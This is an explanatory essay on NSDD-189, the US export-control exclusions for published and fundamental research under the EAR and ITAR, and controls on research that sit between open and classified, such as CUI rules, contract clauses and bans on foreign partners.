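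Reagan chose to keep fundamental research open even though he expected some technology to be lost. The directive's background section repeats the panel's finding that universities contributed little to the loss of technology. It also describes research at universities and federal laboratories as "a small but significant target" of Eastern Bloc intelligence, and warns that the problem may grow as universities work more closely with industry.

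The policy paragraph begins with the aim that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". This alone would not bind an agency to much, because an official could always reply that openness was not possible in a particular case. The next sentence sets a firmer rule that, where national security requires control, "the mechanism for control" of information from federally funded fundamental research is classification.

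Agencies also have to decide whether classification is appropriate before they award a grant, contract or cooperative agreement. This protects the university, which learns the terms before it hires students and commits a laboratory. But nobody knows in advance what research will find, so the directive also requires agencies to review their awards "periodically" for potential classification. It sets no timetable, and the results may already be in print by the time of a review. Separately, both the executive order on classification in force in 1985 and the present one, Executive Order 13526, bar officials from classifying basic scientific research information that is not clearly related to national security.

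The last sentence, which has the most force, forbids restrictions on "the conduct or reporting" of federally funded fundamental research that is not classified, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". "Reporting" covers papers and talks, and "conduct" presumably covers who may take part. The sentence therefore rules out the panel's first restriction, on foreign participants, unless a statute provides for it. Whether it rules out the second is less clear, because a right to comment on a paper but not change it is arguably not a restriction.

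### The exception for statutes

The final clause drew criticism within months. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that academics were relieved when they first read the directive, but that a closer reading revealed "a loophole". It also reported that a cover memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive emphasised that agencies could still control unclassified information under laws that expressly gave them that power. The memorandum did not mention protecting openness or using such powers with caution.

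The criticism is logically correct. The State Department relies on a statute, the Arms Export Control Act, to require licences for unclassified technical data. If the department required a licence for unclassified fundamental research, it could answer any complaint by saying that an applicable statute provided for the restriction. The Commerce Department could say the same about the EAR. The exception therefore allows both sets of rules to apply to government-funded university research, which the panel had wanted to prevent.

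Scientists have had more protection in practice, because State and Commerce both wrote exclusions for fundamental research into their own regulations. However, this means that a researcher who wants to know whether she needs a licence has to read the regulations. NSDD-189 won't tell her. John Reece Roth's work on plasma actuators was unclassified, the Air Force paid for it and he did part of it in a university laboratory, yet he still went to prison under the export statute. (The directive might not have covered his project anyway, since designing flight controls for a particular drone looks more like development than fundamental research.)

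What else the exception covers depends on how one reads it. The cover memorandum referred to authority that Congress had provided "expressly for that purpose". On that reading, an agency needs a law that authorises control of unclassified information, and its general power to set grant terms is not enough. The export statutes probably meet this test, as do several others on a Congressional Research Service list that includes the Atomic Energy Act, the patent secrecy provisions and laws passed after the attacks of September 2001. On a looser reading, any agency regulation issued under any statute would count, which would leave the rule with little effect.

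### Scope and legal force

The directive applies to federally funded research at "colleges, universities, and laboratories". It does not cover a chemist whose university pays for her work from its own endowment, or a company that does research with its own money. They are not necessarily worse off, because the government usually has no power to classify what they find, but NSDD-189 gives them no assurance about other controls. The word "laboratories" plainly includes the federal laboratories mentioned in the background section, but the directive does not specify whether it includes a company's laboratory working under a federal contract.

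NSDD-189 is also only executive policy. A president can change or revoke it without Congress, and could do so in secret, because presidents do not have to publish national security directives. A professor whose funding agency ignores it probably cannot enforce it in court, since such directives generally instruct officials and do not create rights for anyone else. Congress can override it by passing a statute, as the last clause allows. Its text also refers to the policy of "this Administration", which left office in January 1989. For these reasons, universities have repeatedly asked later administrations to confirm that the policy still applies.

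### Reaffirmations from 2001 to 2024

Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, confirmed the policy in a letter of 1 November 2001 to Harold Brown, a former defense secretary. The letter came seven weeks after the September 11 attacks, when many officials wanted less openness. Rice wrote that NSDD-189 would remain in effect while the administration reviewed the export controls that affected basic research, and no replacement followed.

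The Congressional Research Service (2003) found no consensus on how to balance publication and security. Some people thought classification was still the right tool and that new restrictions would only harm science. Others wanted scientists to regulate themselves, as biologists had done at the 1975 Asilomar conference, where they agreed on safety limits for experiments with recombinant DNA.

Meanwhile, parts of the Defense Department were adding restrictions to unclassified research. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* describes a memorandum of 26 June 2008 in which John Young, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, told the armed services and defense agencies to stop. His successor, Ashton Carter, issued a nearly identical memorandum on 24 May 2010. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) could not tell what had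 prompted it, but the department may well have found that its staff were not following the first one. Carter also told programme managers not to set up or run fundamental research awards in ways that would subject them to export controls, or to limits on publication or on foreign researchers.

Carter's wording differs from Reagan's in two ways. First, he called classification "the only appropriate mechanism", whereas the 1985 text has no "only" in that sentence. The National Academies' *Overview of DOD-Sponsored Fundamental Research* later quoted Carter's stronger version as if it came from NSDD-189. Second, Carter widened the exception from statutes to "statutes, regulations, or executive orders". That November, President Obama signed Executive Order 13556, which created the system for controlled unclassified information (CUI). Under Carter's version, such an order could justify restricting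 fundamental research even if no statute did.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) revived the question of a category between classified and unrestricted research, and the National Science Foundation asked JASON for advice. JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) recommended that the foundation support reaffirming NSDD-189's principles and discourage using new CUI categories to place intermediate controls on fundamental research. JASON also found problems in the conduct of Chinese institutions, including undisclosed commitments and one-sided collaborations, but favored addressing them through disclosure.

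In 2024, JASON asked whether circumstances had changed enough to reconsider the case for unrestricted fundamental research. It judged that the principles "remain valid", but this time it was more willing to consider a grey area, citing the Corson panel's. It advised the foundation to assess projects individually instead of listing sensitive fields, because two projects in the same field can carry very different risks. A project would be sensitive if releasing information about it could have a "significant, direct, and predictable impact on national security". The foundation, the researcher and her university would then negotiate precautions. JASON urged caution about formal controls, which raise the cost of research and discourage some people from doing it in the United States.

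The changes JASON described make one of the panel's four conditions easier to meet and another harder. Academic research is now closer to commercial use, so more fields would meet the condition about a short path to application. But China now publishes more scholarly papers each year than the United States, so there are probably fewer technologies for which the United States and its friends are the only source. China is also much better than the Soviet Union was at turning research into products, which weakens the argument for security by accomplishment. JASON concluded that protecting American research would not be enough to keep the United States ahead, and that the country would have to invest more in its own science.

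### Status in 2026

NSDD-189 appears to be still in force in December 2026, and no later president is known to have revoked or amended it. COGR, an association of research universities, reported in September 2025 that the Defense Department had reaffirmed its commitment to the directive. The department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, also still uses the directive to define fundamental research in its staff guide for reviewing grant proposals, which it updated in 2026 (Department of War, 2026).

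Recent efforts to tighten the rules have mostly worked through Congress or funding conditions rather than the directive. In the same month as the reaffirmation, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) accused the department of failing to protect the research it paid for, and examined projects with partners linked to the Chinese military. Some members of Congress wanted to go further with the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal science funding to researchers who worked with certain Chinese and other foreign institutions. Universities lobbied against it, and *Washington Update* (2026), from APLU, an association of public universities, reported that Congress had left it out of the annual defence act that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025.

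That act did include a narrower restriction, Section 215, which bars the department from funding a university to do fundamental research with institutions on a published list of foreign bodies that it considers a risk, unless an official grants a waiver. According to the university association AAU, Section 215 extends a similar rule in the previous year's act. Because Congress imposed these restrictions by law, they fall within the directive's exception for statutes.

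The department's policy is harder to reconcile with the directive. In January 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael announced new protections for research the department funds (*The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*). The resulting guide bans collaborating with anyone on any of thirteen government lists, or using their equipment. It distinguishes this wider ban from actions "prohibited by law". A ban on working with particular people looks like a restriction on the conduct of research, which the directive allows only where a statute provides for it. The department could answer that it is choosing whom to fund, and that researchers who take the money can still publish everything they find. On that view, NSDD-189 protects the flow of information but doesn't give anyone a right to a grant.

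The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, takes a similar approach. It calls for a ban on fundamental research funding for high-risk entities, automated vetting of proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects. Its research security section builds on a memorandum about foreign interference from Trump's first term. The section describes American research as open but does not mention NSDD-189.

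## What the regulations exclude as published or fundamental research

Both the EAR and the ITAR exclude published information and the results of fundamental research. A scientist can send excluded information to anyone, including a colleague in China, without asking Commerce or State for permission. A licence exception is narrower because it usually has conditions about the recipient or the destination. Commerce and State define the exclusions differently, and Commerce's version covers considerably more.

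### Published information

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The Bureau of Industry and Security's examples include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and public websites. A paper behind a journal's paywall qualifies, because anyone can pay to read it. Companies that post the weights of their AI models online rely on the same section.

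A manuscript can qualify as published before it appears in print. The exclusion covers drafts that an author sends to co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, as long as she intends the information to become public if the journal or conference accepts it. She can therefore email such a draft to a co-author in Shanghai without a licence.

When Commerce revised these definitions, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole" because the owner of controlled technology could briefly put it on an obscure website. The department did not dispute this in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). It confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR and noted that other laws deal with people who post information they don't own. With a few exceptions for software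 and firearms, a company can therefore publish its own unclassified technology without a Commerce licence, even if it needed a licence to email the same technology to one customer the day before.

The ITAR's public domain provision, section 120.34, has an older and narrower list. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022), published information is in the public domain if people can get it through bookstores, unrestricted subscriptions, second-class mail (which the Postal Service renamed in 1996), libraries, patents or open conferences. The conferences must be in the United States, whereas the EAR accept open conferences anywhere. The ITAR list does not mention websites or drafts sent to reviewers. Unlimited distribution "in any form" also counts, but only after the responsible government department approves it.

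### Fundamental research

Section 734.8 of the EAR keeps NSDD-189's test for fundamental research, which is whether scientists ordinarily publish the results. It adds mathematics to the fields covered and requires that the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". The exclusion covers technology and software that arise from this research, provided the researchers intend to publish them. Commerce treats results as intended for publication to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it does not matter whether a journal accepts the paper.

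The EAR definition applies the same criteria wherever the research takes place and whoever does it. Older Commerce rules had separate provisions for universities, federal laboratories and companies, but the 2016 revision merged them. Eleven commenters asked Commerce to keep a sentence presuming that university research is fundamental. The department said the presumption still existed but left it out of the regulation because it doesn't affect whether research qualifies for the exclusion.

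The EAR exclusion allows some review before publication. A sponsor may check a paper for confidential information that it gave the researchers, or for inventions it wants to patent, if the patent check delays publication only temporarily. Federal agencies and federally funded research centres may also review their own scientists' papers.

The ITAR exclude fundamental research only at "accredited institutions of higher learning in the U.S." Company laboratories, foreign universities and independent research institutes do not qualify. The definition otherwise follows NSDD-189, but a university loses the exclusion if it accepts "other restrictions on publication" of the results. The provision does not list the kinds of review that a university may accept.

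It is also unclear whether the ITAR exclusion protects results before publication. Section 120.34 begins by defining the public domain as information "which is published", and the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* warns that unpublished results may not qualify without approval from the responsible government agency. But on that reading the fundamental research provision would add very little, because published papers already qualify through libraries and subscriptions. The broader reading, which covers unpublished results, is probably better, but a university with foreign students on an ITAR-related project takes some risk in relying on it.

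The regimes also differ when a federal contract restricts unclassified research, for example by keeping foreign nationals off the project or letting the agency withhold permission to publish. Under the EAR, the results can qualify for the exclusion once the researchers have satisfied all the government's controls and are free to publish. Under the ITAR, government-funded university research does not qualify if specific access and dissemination controls apply to the results. A general reminder in the contract to obey export law does not count as a specific control under the EAR.

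One commenter on the 2016 rule argued that classification was the only way the government could restrict research it funded, which is close to the principle of NSDD-189. Commerce called this "incorrect" because the EAR let it control unclassified technology, and gave the example of government-funded research that fails the conditions in section 734.8.

### What remains controlled

The research exclusions cover information, and under the EAR also software, but not equipment. Two commenters asked Commerce to exclude physical products of fundamental research too, but it refused because it thought the policy reasons for the exclusion applied only to technology and software. A professor who can publish everything she has learned about casting a turbine blade may therefore still need a licence to send a sample blade to a colleague in India.

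Controlled technology that a laboratory receives to do the research also stays controlled. Commerce first proposed a note listing information, equipment and software as inputs that the exclusion does not cover. Six commenters objected that this narrowed NSDD-189, and Commerce adopted a shorter note stating that the exclusion does not apply to controlled technology or software "released to conduct fundamental research". A sponsor's input is free of these controls only if it qualifies for an exclusion itself, for example because the sponsor intends to publish it.

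Publishing encryption software does not always remove it from the EAR. Published source code for encryption software in entry 5D002 is excluded only if it meets the conditions in section 742.15(b), which require a developer who publishes code with non-standard cryptography to notify Commerce and the National Security Agency. Published object code is excluded only if the matching source code meets those conditions. Encryption source code printed in a book is not subject to the EAR, but the same code on a disk can be. These rules apply to software, so a mathematician who describes a new cipher in a journal article can rely on the ordinary exclusion for published technology.

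A second exception covers technology and software for producing certain firearms. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Published*, these stay subject to the EAR when someone posts them online in a form ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool.

The EAR, like the ITAR's rules on defense services, can require a licence for help that draws only on public information. Section 744.6 restricts Americans' work on foreign missile, chemical weapon and biological weapon programmes, among others.

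### Five research projects

Suppose a university laboratory in Ohio is looking for a faster way to cast single-crystal turbine blades. Without the fundamental research exclusion, its results for civil engines would fall under entry 9E003 and its results for fighter engines would be ITAR technical data. One of its graduate students is a Chinese citizen on a student visa. The table shows whether the exclusion would cover the results under four funding arrangements, and what would happen if a company did the research itself.

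| Arrangement | Civil engine (EAR) | Fighter engine (ITAR) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal grant with no restrictions | Excluded | Probably excluded |
| Company sponsor may delay papers for 60 days to file patents | Excluded | Probably excluded |
| Company sponsor may veto papers | Controlled | Controlled |
| Company sponsor supplies its secret process sheet | Results excluded, sheet controlled | Results uncertain, sheet controlled |
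| Company's own scientists write a paper for a journal | Excluded | Not excluded |

Under the open grant, the researchers are free to publish and have accepted no restrictions, so the student can see the results as they come in. The only doubt is whether the ITAR allows this before the results are published.

The EAR permit the patent review because its sole purpose is to protect patent rights and the delay is temporary. The ITAR have no matching provision, so a university would have to argue that a fixed delay is not a restriction on publication. That argument seems reasonable, since the sponsor cannot change the paper or stop it.

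A sponsor's right to veto publication takes the results outside the exclusion even if the sponsor never uses it, because the exclusion under the EAR applies only when the researchers are free to publish. The student would need a licence to see the results, and for the fighter engine the State Department would refuse one as a matter of policy. If the sponsor later gave up its veto, the civil results would qualify for the exclusion from then on.

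A contract that bars foreign staff creates a similar problem. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* treats such a clause as ending the exclusion, along with "side deals" in which a professor privately promises a sponsor confidentiality. Side deals are particularly dangerous for a university because its export control office may approve a project based on the contract without knowing about the promise.

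In the fourth arrangement, the sponsor lets the laboratory publish its findings and reviews papers only to remove its own secrets. The EAR permit this review, so the student can work with the new results, but he needs a licence to read the process sheet. Keeping the two separate can be hard if nobody can understand the results without the sheet. If the sponsor also stops the laboratory from publishing some of its findings, those findings may become subject to the EAR, as a Commerce Department brochure explains.

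The company's scientists can use the EAR exclusion if their employer has left them free to publish. They can then share the draft with a foreign co-author, even if the journal rejects it. But if managers plan to read the results before deciding what to release, it is hard to say that the company already intends to publish them. The work may also fail to qualify if companies do not "ordinarily" publish research of its kind. A paper on why crystals form defects probably qualifies, but a full set of furnace settings for a production line might not. Under the ITAR, the company cannot use the exclusion because it is not a university.

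### The 2015 proposal to require approval

Once a journal prints the company's fighter engine paper, subscribers and libraries have it, and by the plain words of section 120.34 it is in the public domain. But if the paper contains technical data, sending it to a foreign editor before publication may be an unlicensed export.

In June 2015, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed that technical data would not be in the public domain if someone had made it public without authorisation, "whether or not developed with government funding". Authorisation could come from State's licensing office, the Defense Department's Office of Security Review, or a contracting agency or other official with the power to release the data. Posting technical data on the internet without approval would be a violation even if the person posting it did not know that any foreigner would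 read it.

The proposal also covered people who repeated what others had published. They would break the law only if they knew that the original release was unauthorised, so they would have to stop once the government told them it was.

Other parts of State's proposal would have helped researchers by counting drafts sent to reviewers as public domain and extending the research exclusion to government-funded work outside universities. But the proposal would also have required researchers to be free to publish "without any restriction or delay", which would have made even a short patent review a problem. Eleven organisations and individuals told Commerce that the two departments' different standards on review would make compliance difficult.

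State said the approval requirement was "not new" and only made an existing duty more explicit. A practical argument for the requirement is that, without it, someone who stole or leaked a missile's drawings could end the controls on them by posting them online. But it would also have covered an engineer who wanted to publish something she had worked out herself, with no government money or data. Commerce received thirty comments opposing a provision, almost certainly this one, in State's public domain definition that had no counterpart in Commerce's. It replied that the comments were outside the scope of its rule.

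A year later, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2016) adopted new definitions of "export" and "release" and left the remaining definitions for "separate rulemakings". State never adopted the approval requirement. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) moved the public domain provision from section 120.11 to 120.34, where it still has no general approval requirement.

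Stagg, P.C., a New York law firm, sued over the State Department's interpretation of the ITAR. The firm wanted to use technical examples from bookstores and libraries in talks and free teaching materials about the ITAR, and to combine and modify some of them. The government had never authorised the release of these examples, and State had warned in 2013 that combining public domain data for use with a defense article would usually create a new data set outside the public domain. At a hearing in 2016, the government's lawyers confirmed that they read the existing rules as Stagg feared.

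State then retreated somewhat, saying on its website that nobody needs approval to republish information from library books. In 2019 the trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla, went further, finding that the ITAR nowhere "mention, or conceivably imply" that public domain status requires prior authorisation, as quoted by Courthouse News. In *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020), the Second Circuit agreed that the firm needed no licence for what it planned to do. Since the firm was no longer at risk, the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the licensing system was constitutional.

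The decision protects people who repeat information that is already public. It is less useful to the company with the fighter engine paper, because that company would be publishing technical data for the first time. The company could point out that only one of the routes in section 120.34 mentions approval. But State's 2015 notice shows that the department thinks a first release needs authorisation, so a cautious company would ask before submitting the paper.

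### The withholding problem

Under the EAR, a scientist who decides not to publish a dangerous result can face more restrictions than one who publishes it. Suppose a chemist with an open university grant discovers an easy way to make a toxic chemical. While she intends to publish, her results are outside the EAR, and she can discuss them with anyone. She then decides the method is too dangerous to publish but wants to send it to a few foreign toxicologists who could develop a test for the chemical.

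Under a note to section 734.8, results become subject to the EAR once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep them "restricted or proprietary". The note makes no exception for people who withhold results for safety.

If the chemist's method is EAR99, she can still send it to most countries without a licence. But if it matches an entry on the Commerce Control List that requires a licence for Brazil, she needs one to email it to a toxicologist in São Paulo or show it to a Brazilian colleague in her own building. Even then, she could post the whole method on a public website without a Commerce licence, so the rules make it easier for her to publish the method than to share it privately with the few people who could help.

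The note makes more sense for trade secrets. A company might develop a manufacturing process in an open research project, decide to keep it from its American competitors, and then sell it to a foreign manufacturer. If the exclusion still applied, the government could not control the sale. But Commerce used the same wording for a company protecting its profits and a scientist trying to prevent harm. This became a practical problem in 2012, when US officials considered sharing the details of bird flu experiments only with selected scientists.

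The chemist could reduce the problem by delaying publication instead of abandoning it, perhaps until the toxicologists have a working test. Commerce removed "or delay" from a proposed condition in 2016 because papers are often late for reasons unrelated to their sensitivity. Section 734.7 also lets her share the draft with researchers doing fundamental research if she still intends to publish. The EAR set no time limit, but her argument would be weaker if she had no date or event in mind.

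She could also publish the discovery and leave out the method. The published discovery would not be subject to the EAR, but the method would be if she had decided to withhold it. Caltech's *Frequently Asked Questions* is stricter, warning that research is not fundamental if the researcher restricts publication of the methods used.

The researcher could also voluntarily submit the paper for government review. Under a different note to section 734.8, research that goes through such a review counts as intended for publication when the researcher releases it "consistent with the prepublication review and any resulting controls". If officials advised her to share the method only with named experts, she could argue that doing so was consistent with the review. But Commerce may have meant the note to cover only ordinary publication, so she would be wise to get its answer in writing.

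The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR Definitions FAQs* (2016) confirms that the exclusion for teaching lets a professor discuss recent, unpublished laboratory results in a university catalogue course, even if some of her students come from countries that would normally require a licence. Read literally, the exclusion would let the chemist explain her method to a lecture hall of foreign students, even though she could not email it to one toxicologist. Commerce was presumably thinking of results that the professor would publish later.

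The ITAR is less clear. State's 2015 proposal included a note almost identical to the Commerce one, but State did not adopt it. A university could argue that its own decision to withhold a result is not a restriction it has "accepted" from anyone else. But relying on that argument to send unpublished results abroad would be risky, given the doubts about whether such results qualify at all.

### Exemptions in other countries

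The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries agree on common export control lists, exempts technology in the public domain and "basic scientific research". The US defines published information much as Wassenaar does, but its research exemption is different. Wassenaar defines basic scientific research as work done mainly to learn the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". This definition does not depend on whether the researchers intend to publish or where they work.

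The European Union uses the same exemption in Regulation 2021/821, its main law on dual-use exports. For most engineers, it is narrower than the US exclusion. A project to cast better turbine blades has a practical aim, so a laboratory in Munich could not call it basic scientific research, even if it planned to publish everything. Its results would qualify as public domain only once they were available to the public, and on a strict reading the laboratory might need an authorisation to publish them.

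The European exemption can be broader than the American one for research withheld from publication. If a physicist in Europe studies how crystals form with no application in mind, her work is basic scientific research whether or not she publishes it. She can share unpublished results with only a few colleagues abroad without losing the exemption, but an American physicist could not safely assume the same.

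The United Kingdom kept the exemption for basic scientific research after leaving the EU. Section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002 also limits the government's power to make export rules. Ministers may not regulate the communication of information in the ordinary course of scientific research, or its release to the public, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than necessary. This protection covers applied research too, but a restriction the government considers necessary stands unless a court disagrees.

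Australia moved closer to the American approach in 2024, when its parliament amended the Defence Trade Controls Act to restrict sharing controlled technology with certain foreign nationals inside the country. After universities raised concerns, the government added an exemption for fundamental research. It covers basic and applied research if the results are intended for public disclosure or "would ordinarily be published or shared broadly", and if no defence or security restrictions apply to their disclosure. The second alternative may help with the withholding problem. An Australian chemist who withheld one dangerous result could argue that chemists ordinarily publish results of that kind, although a court might decide that chemists do not ordinarily publish recipes too dangerous to print.

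## Restrictions on research that is neither open nor classified

Under NSDD-189, issued in 1985, fundamental research is either unrestricted or classified, but this rule has never fully described what agencies do. Both before and after the directive, they have asked scientists to submit papers for review, written limits into contracts, labelled unclassified information as sensitive and barred researchers from working with particular foreign institutions. Only some of these controls can stop a scientist from publishing.

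| What the control restricts | Typical form | Can the researcher publish? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publication | Voluntary review | Yes, even if the reviewer objects |
| Publication | Contract clause requiring the sponsor's approval | Only with approval |
| Participants | Contract clause keeping foreign nationals off the project | Usually |
| Storage and access | CUI rules for rooms, computers and documents | Only after the agency releases the information |
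| Partners | Ban on using a grant to work with listed foreign institutions | Yes |

### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, wrote to the institute about its journals and conferences on cryptography. He warned that authors might break the ITAR if they published such work, or presented it to foreigners, without a licence. Meyer did not mention that he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. After reporters found out, the agency said he had written on his own initiative, and a Senate committee later accepted this.

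The letter worried researchers anyway. At a symposium at Cornell that October, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented papers on behalf of two of his students, because the university's lawyer thought a tenured professor could better withstand a long court case. At MIT, Ronald Rivest and his colleagues put off mailing copies of their report on the RSA cipher, which now protects much internet traffic. The government prosecuted nobody, and in 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using the ITAR to license scientists' own ideas about cryptography would be unconstitutional.

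Admiral Inman, who ran the NSA before moving to the CIA, then tried to negotiate. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its members came mostly from mathematics, computing and engineering societies, and the NSA's general counsel also took part. The agency was interested in a law that would let it stop some papers. In February 1981 the group recommended voluntary review as an experiment, but did not endorse such a law.

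Under the group's plan, an author could send the NSA a manuscript before publishing it. The agency would reply promptly, suggest any changes or deletions and explain them as far as secrecy allowed. If the author disagreed, she could ask a five-member committee for its opinion. The agency would choose only two of the members. The author could then publish whatever she liked. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, dissented, arguing that the government had not shown a need for any restraint and that review would harm the field.

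Some academics and companies submitted papers and others refused. The agency seems to have objected to only a small share of those it received. This could mean that few papers were dangerous, or that people with dangerous results did not submit them.

In 1989 the system failed to keep a cryptography paper from becoming public. Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose papers Hellman had presented, was by then working at Xerox and had designed ciphers that ran quickly in software. Xerox sent his paper on them to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But copies had already gone to outside reviewers, and one reached John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed controls on encryption. He posted it on the internet.

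The scheme appears to have lapsed without a formal end. It depended on a small field of cryptographers who mostly lived in the United States and were willing to cooperate, but by the late 1980s cryptographers were holding large annual conferences in Europe as well as America. The government turned to export licences for encryption software, which led to Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit. In 2026 the NSA again relied on requests, this time to AI companies whose models had found weaknesses in encryption.

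### Clauses in research contracts

After 2001, universities complained that federal contracts for unclassified research increasingly limited what they could publish and whom they could employ. Such terms bind the university, unlike a request, which a researcher can ignore. The university associations AAU and COGR set up a task force to collect examples of these restrictions.

In its first survey, covering part of 2003 and 2004, twenty universities reported 138 such clauses. Some required the agency's approval before publication, and others barred foreign nationals from the project or required approval for each of them. In a second survey, in 2007 and 2008, the universities reported about 180.

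Many clauses came from the Defense Department, often through a company that had won the main contract and passed its terms on to a university. One standard defence clause forbade contractors to release any unclassified information about a contract without approval. This may be sensible for a firm building a radar, but it takes a university's work outside the fundamental research exclusion. (The department added an exception for fundamental research to the clause in 2013.)

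The universities got many of the clauses removed or changed to terms they could accept. They accepted others as written, and they lost or turned down some awards. Negotiations could take months, which was a serious problem for a professor who had promised to pay a student from September.

The surveys do not show how common the restrictions were, because they counted clauses at selected universities without comparing them with the total number of awards. The results of the negotiations are more informative, because an agency that drops a restriction when a university objects probably had no strong security reason for it. In many cases, contracting officers may have copied standard text. This helps explain why John Young in 2008 and Ashton Carter in 2010 had to remind the department's staff of NSDD-189.

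### From "sensitive but unclassified" to CUI

Agencies used the phrase "sensitive but unclassified" in the 1980s, but it became much more important after the September 11 attacks. In March 2002, Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, told agencies to review how they protected information about weapons of mass destruction and other information that could help terrorists, even if it was unclassified. There was no single definition of "sensitive". That October, the presidents of the National Academies warned that such vague categories would discourage scientists and might weaken security.

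Each agency had its own labels for sensitive unclassified information, such as "For Official Use Only", and its own rules for handling documents that carried them. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office counted 56 different labels. Officials often could not tell what another agency's label required or whether they could share the document.

President Obama's 2010 order replaced these labels with CUI, and a detailed regulation followed in 2016. CUI must have a basis in law or government-wide policy, so an office can no longer create labels more or less at will, as it could before.

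The rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI) can be demanding for a laboratory. Anyone authorised to hold CUI must keep it in a controlled environment and prevent unauthorised people from seeing or overhearing it. Computers outside the government that hold CUI must generally meet a federal standard with 110 security requirements. A professor could not discuss CUI in an open seminar or leave it on a shared laboratory computer.

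### Whether CUI can control fundamental research

In its 2024 study for the National Science Foundation, JASON examined whether the foundation could use controlled unclassified information (CUI) rules to protect sensitive research it funded. JASON found no existing CUI category that would help identify such research. The closest was export-controlled information, but the export lists mostly describe mature technologies with known uses, and fundamental research usually comes much earlier.

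There was also a legal problem, because the CUI regulation may not cover the results of grant-funded research. The regulation mainly describes agencies sharing information they already have, as when the Census Bureau lets an economist use confidential survey records. The National Science Foundation usually gives a chemist money and no technical information, and she produces the results herself. The regulation excludes information that an outside organisation keeps in its own systems, unless it came from an agency or was created or held for one. Since the foundation's grants generally leave patents and copyright with the researcher, it is hard to argue that she created her results for the government.

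JASON thought the foundation might be able to create a new CUI category, because its founding statute lets it set "security requirements and safeguards" that it considers necessary. However, the foundation would first have to issue a regulation, which could be out of date by the time it took effect. Even then, the rules would bind researchers only through their agreements with the foundation, so they would not apply to identical work in the same laboratory funded by a charity.

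The study noted that none of its members were legal experts and recommended getting a legal opinion. It also described a simpler option of writing any necessary restrictions into individual awards without calling the information CUI. The foundation could fit these restrictions to each project and change them as the research developed.

Either approach could remove the fundamental research exclusion. According to JASON, any restriction on access or dissemination does so automatically. This slightly overstates the rule under the EAR, which allows results to regain the exclusion later. But while the restriction lasts, a seminar attended by foreign students could become an unlicensed export if its subject is on a control list. A clause meant to keep one result private could therefore subject the whole project to licensing.

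JASON also estimated the cost of protection, using figures from the University of Oklahoma, which had spent about $2 million on a building for CUI experiments and $7 million on secure offices. After adding running costs and four security staff, it calculated that protection could add $1 million to $3 million a year to a research programme with a budget of about the same size, roughly doubling its cost. This estimate is probably too high for CUI alone, because the offices met the standard for classified work, but a small university would struggle to pay even half as much.

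The Defense Department deals with the conflict differently. The National Academies report that it has created contractual mechanisms to ensure that it does not treat projects involving CUI as fundamental research. This approach does not violate NSDD-189, which protects only fundamental research. But the contract itself may be what stops scientists from publishing the results. The directive offers little protection if an agency can take ordinary university science outside it by adding a restriction.

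Cole Donovan, who used to work on research security in the White House science office, accepts that CUI and fundamental research are incompatible. But Donovan (2026) argues in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* that the real weakness is in classification. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health have no officials who can classify new information as secret or top secret, so they must ask another agency. He says he has been told that reviews of new research from these agencies therefore "almost never" happen.

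This is a serious difficulty for the open-or-classified rule, which works only if officials notice when a project needs classification and can act. If they cannot act, they have to leave the results open or find a lesser restriction. Donovan wants the government to identify the few results that need protection and keep the area between open and classified research small. He warns that universities tend to take the most cautious course when rules are unclear.

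### Bans on foreign partners

The research security rules of 2025 and 2026 mostly restrict which institutions researchers may work with, rather than what they may publish. Many rely on the Defense Department's list of risky foreign institutions, which Congress required in Section 1286 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019.

In July 2026 the department published a larger version with 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. The University of Illinois told its researchers that the update added more than 25 institutions, including Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships 'damaging for both'*, 88 of the 130 are in mainland China. The 130 include military academies, but also large general universities such as Fudan University and Moscow State University.

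The ban on funding university research with these institutions also covers the use of their equipment, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*. Suppose an American professor has an Air Force grant to study defects in turbine blades. She cannot spend the grant on a joint project with a colleague employed by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, or use that university's furnace for the research. But she can still publish all her results, and the colleague can read them.

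This test depends on where someone works, not on citizenship as the deemed export rule does. The professor can keep a Chinese graduate student employed in her own laboratory on the project, but she cannot partner on it with an American who works at Shanghai Jiao Tong.

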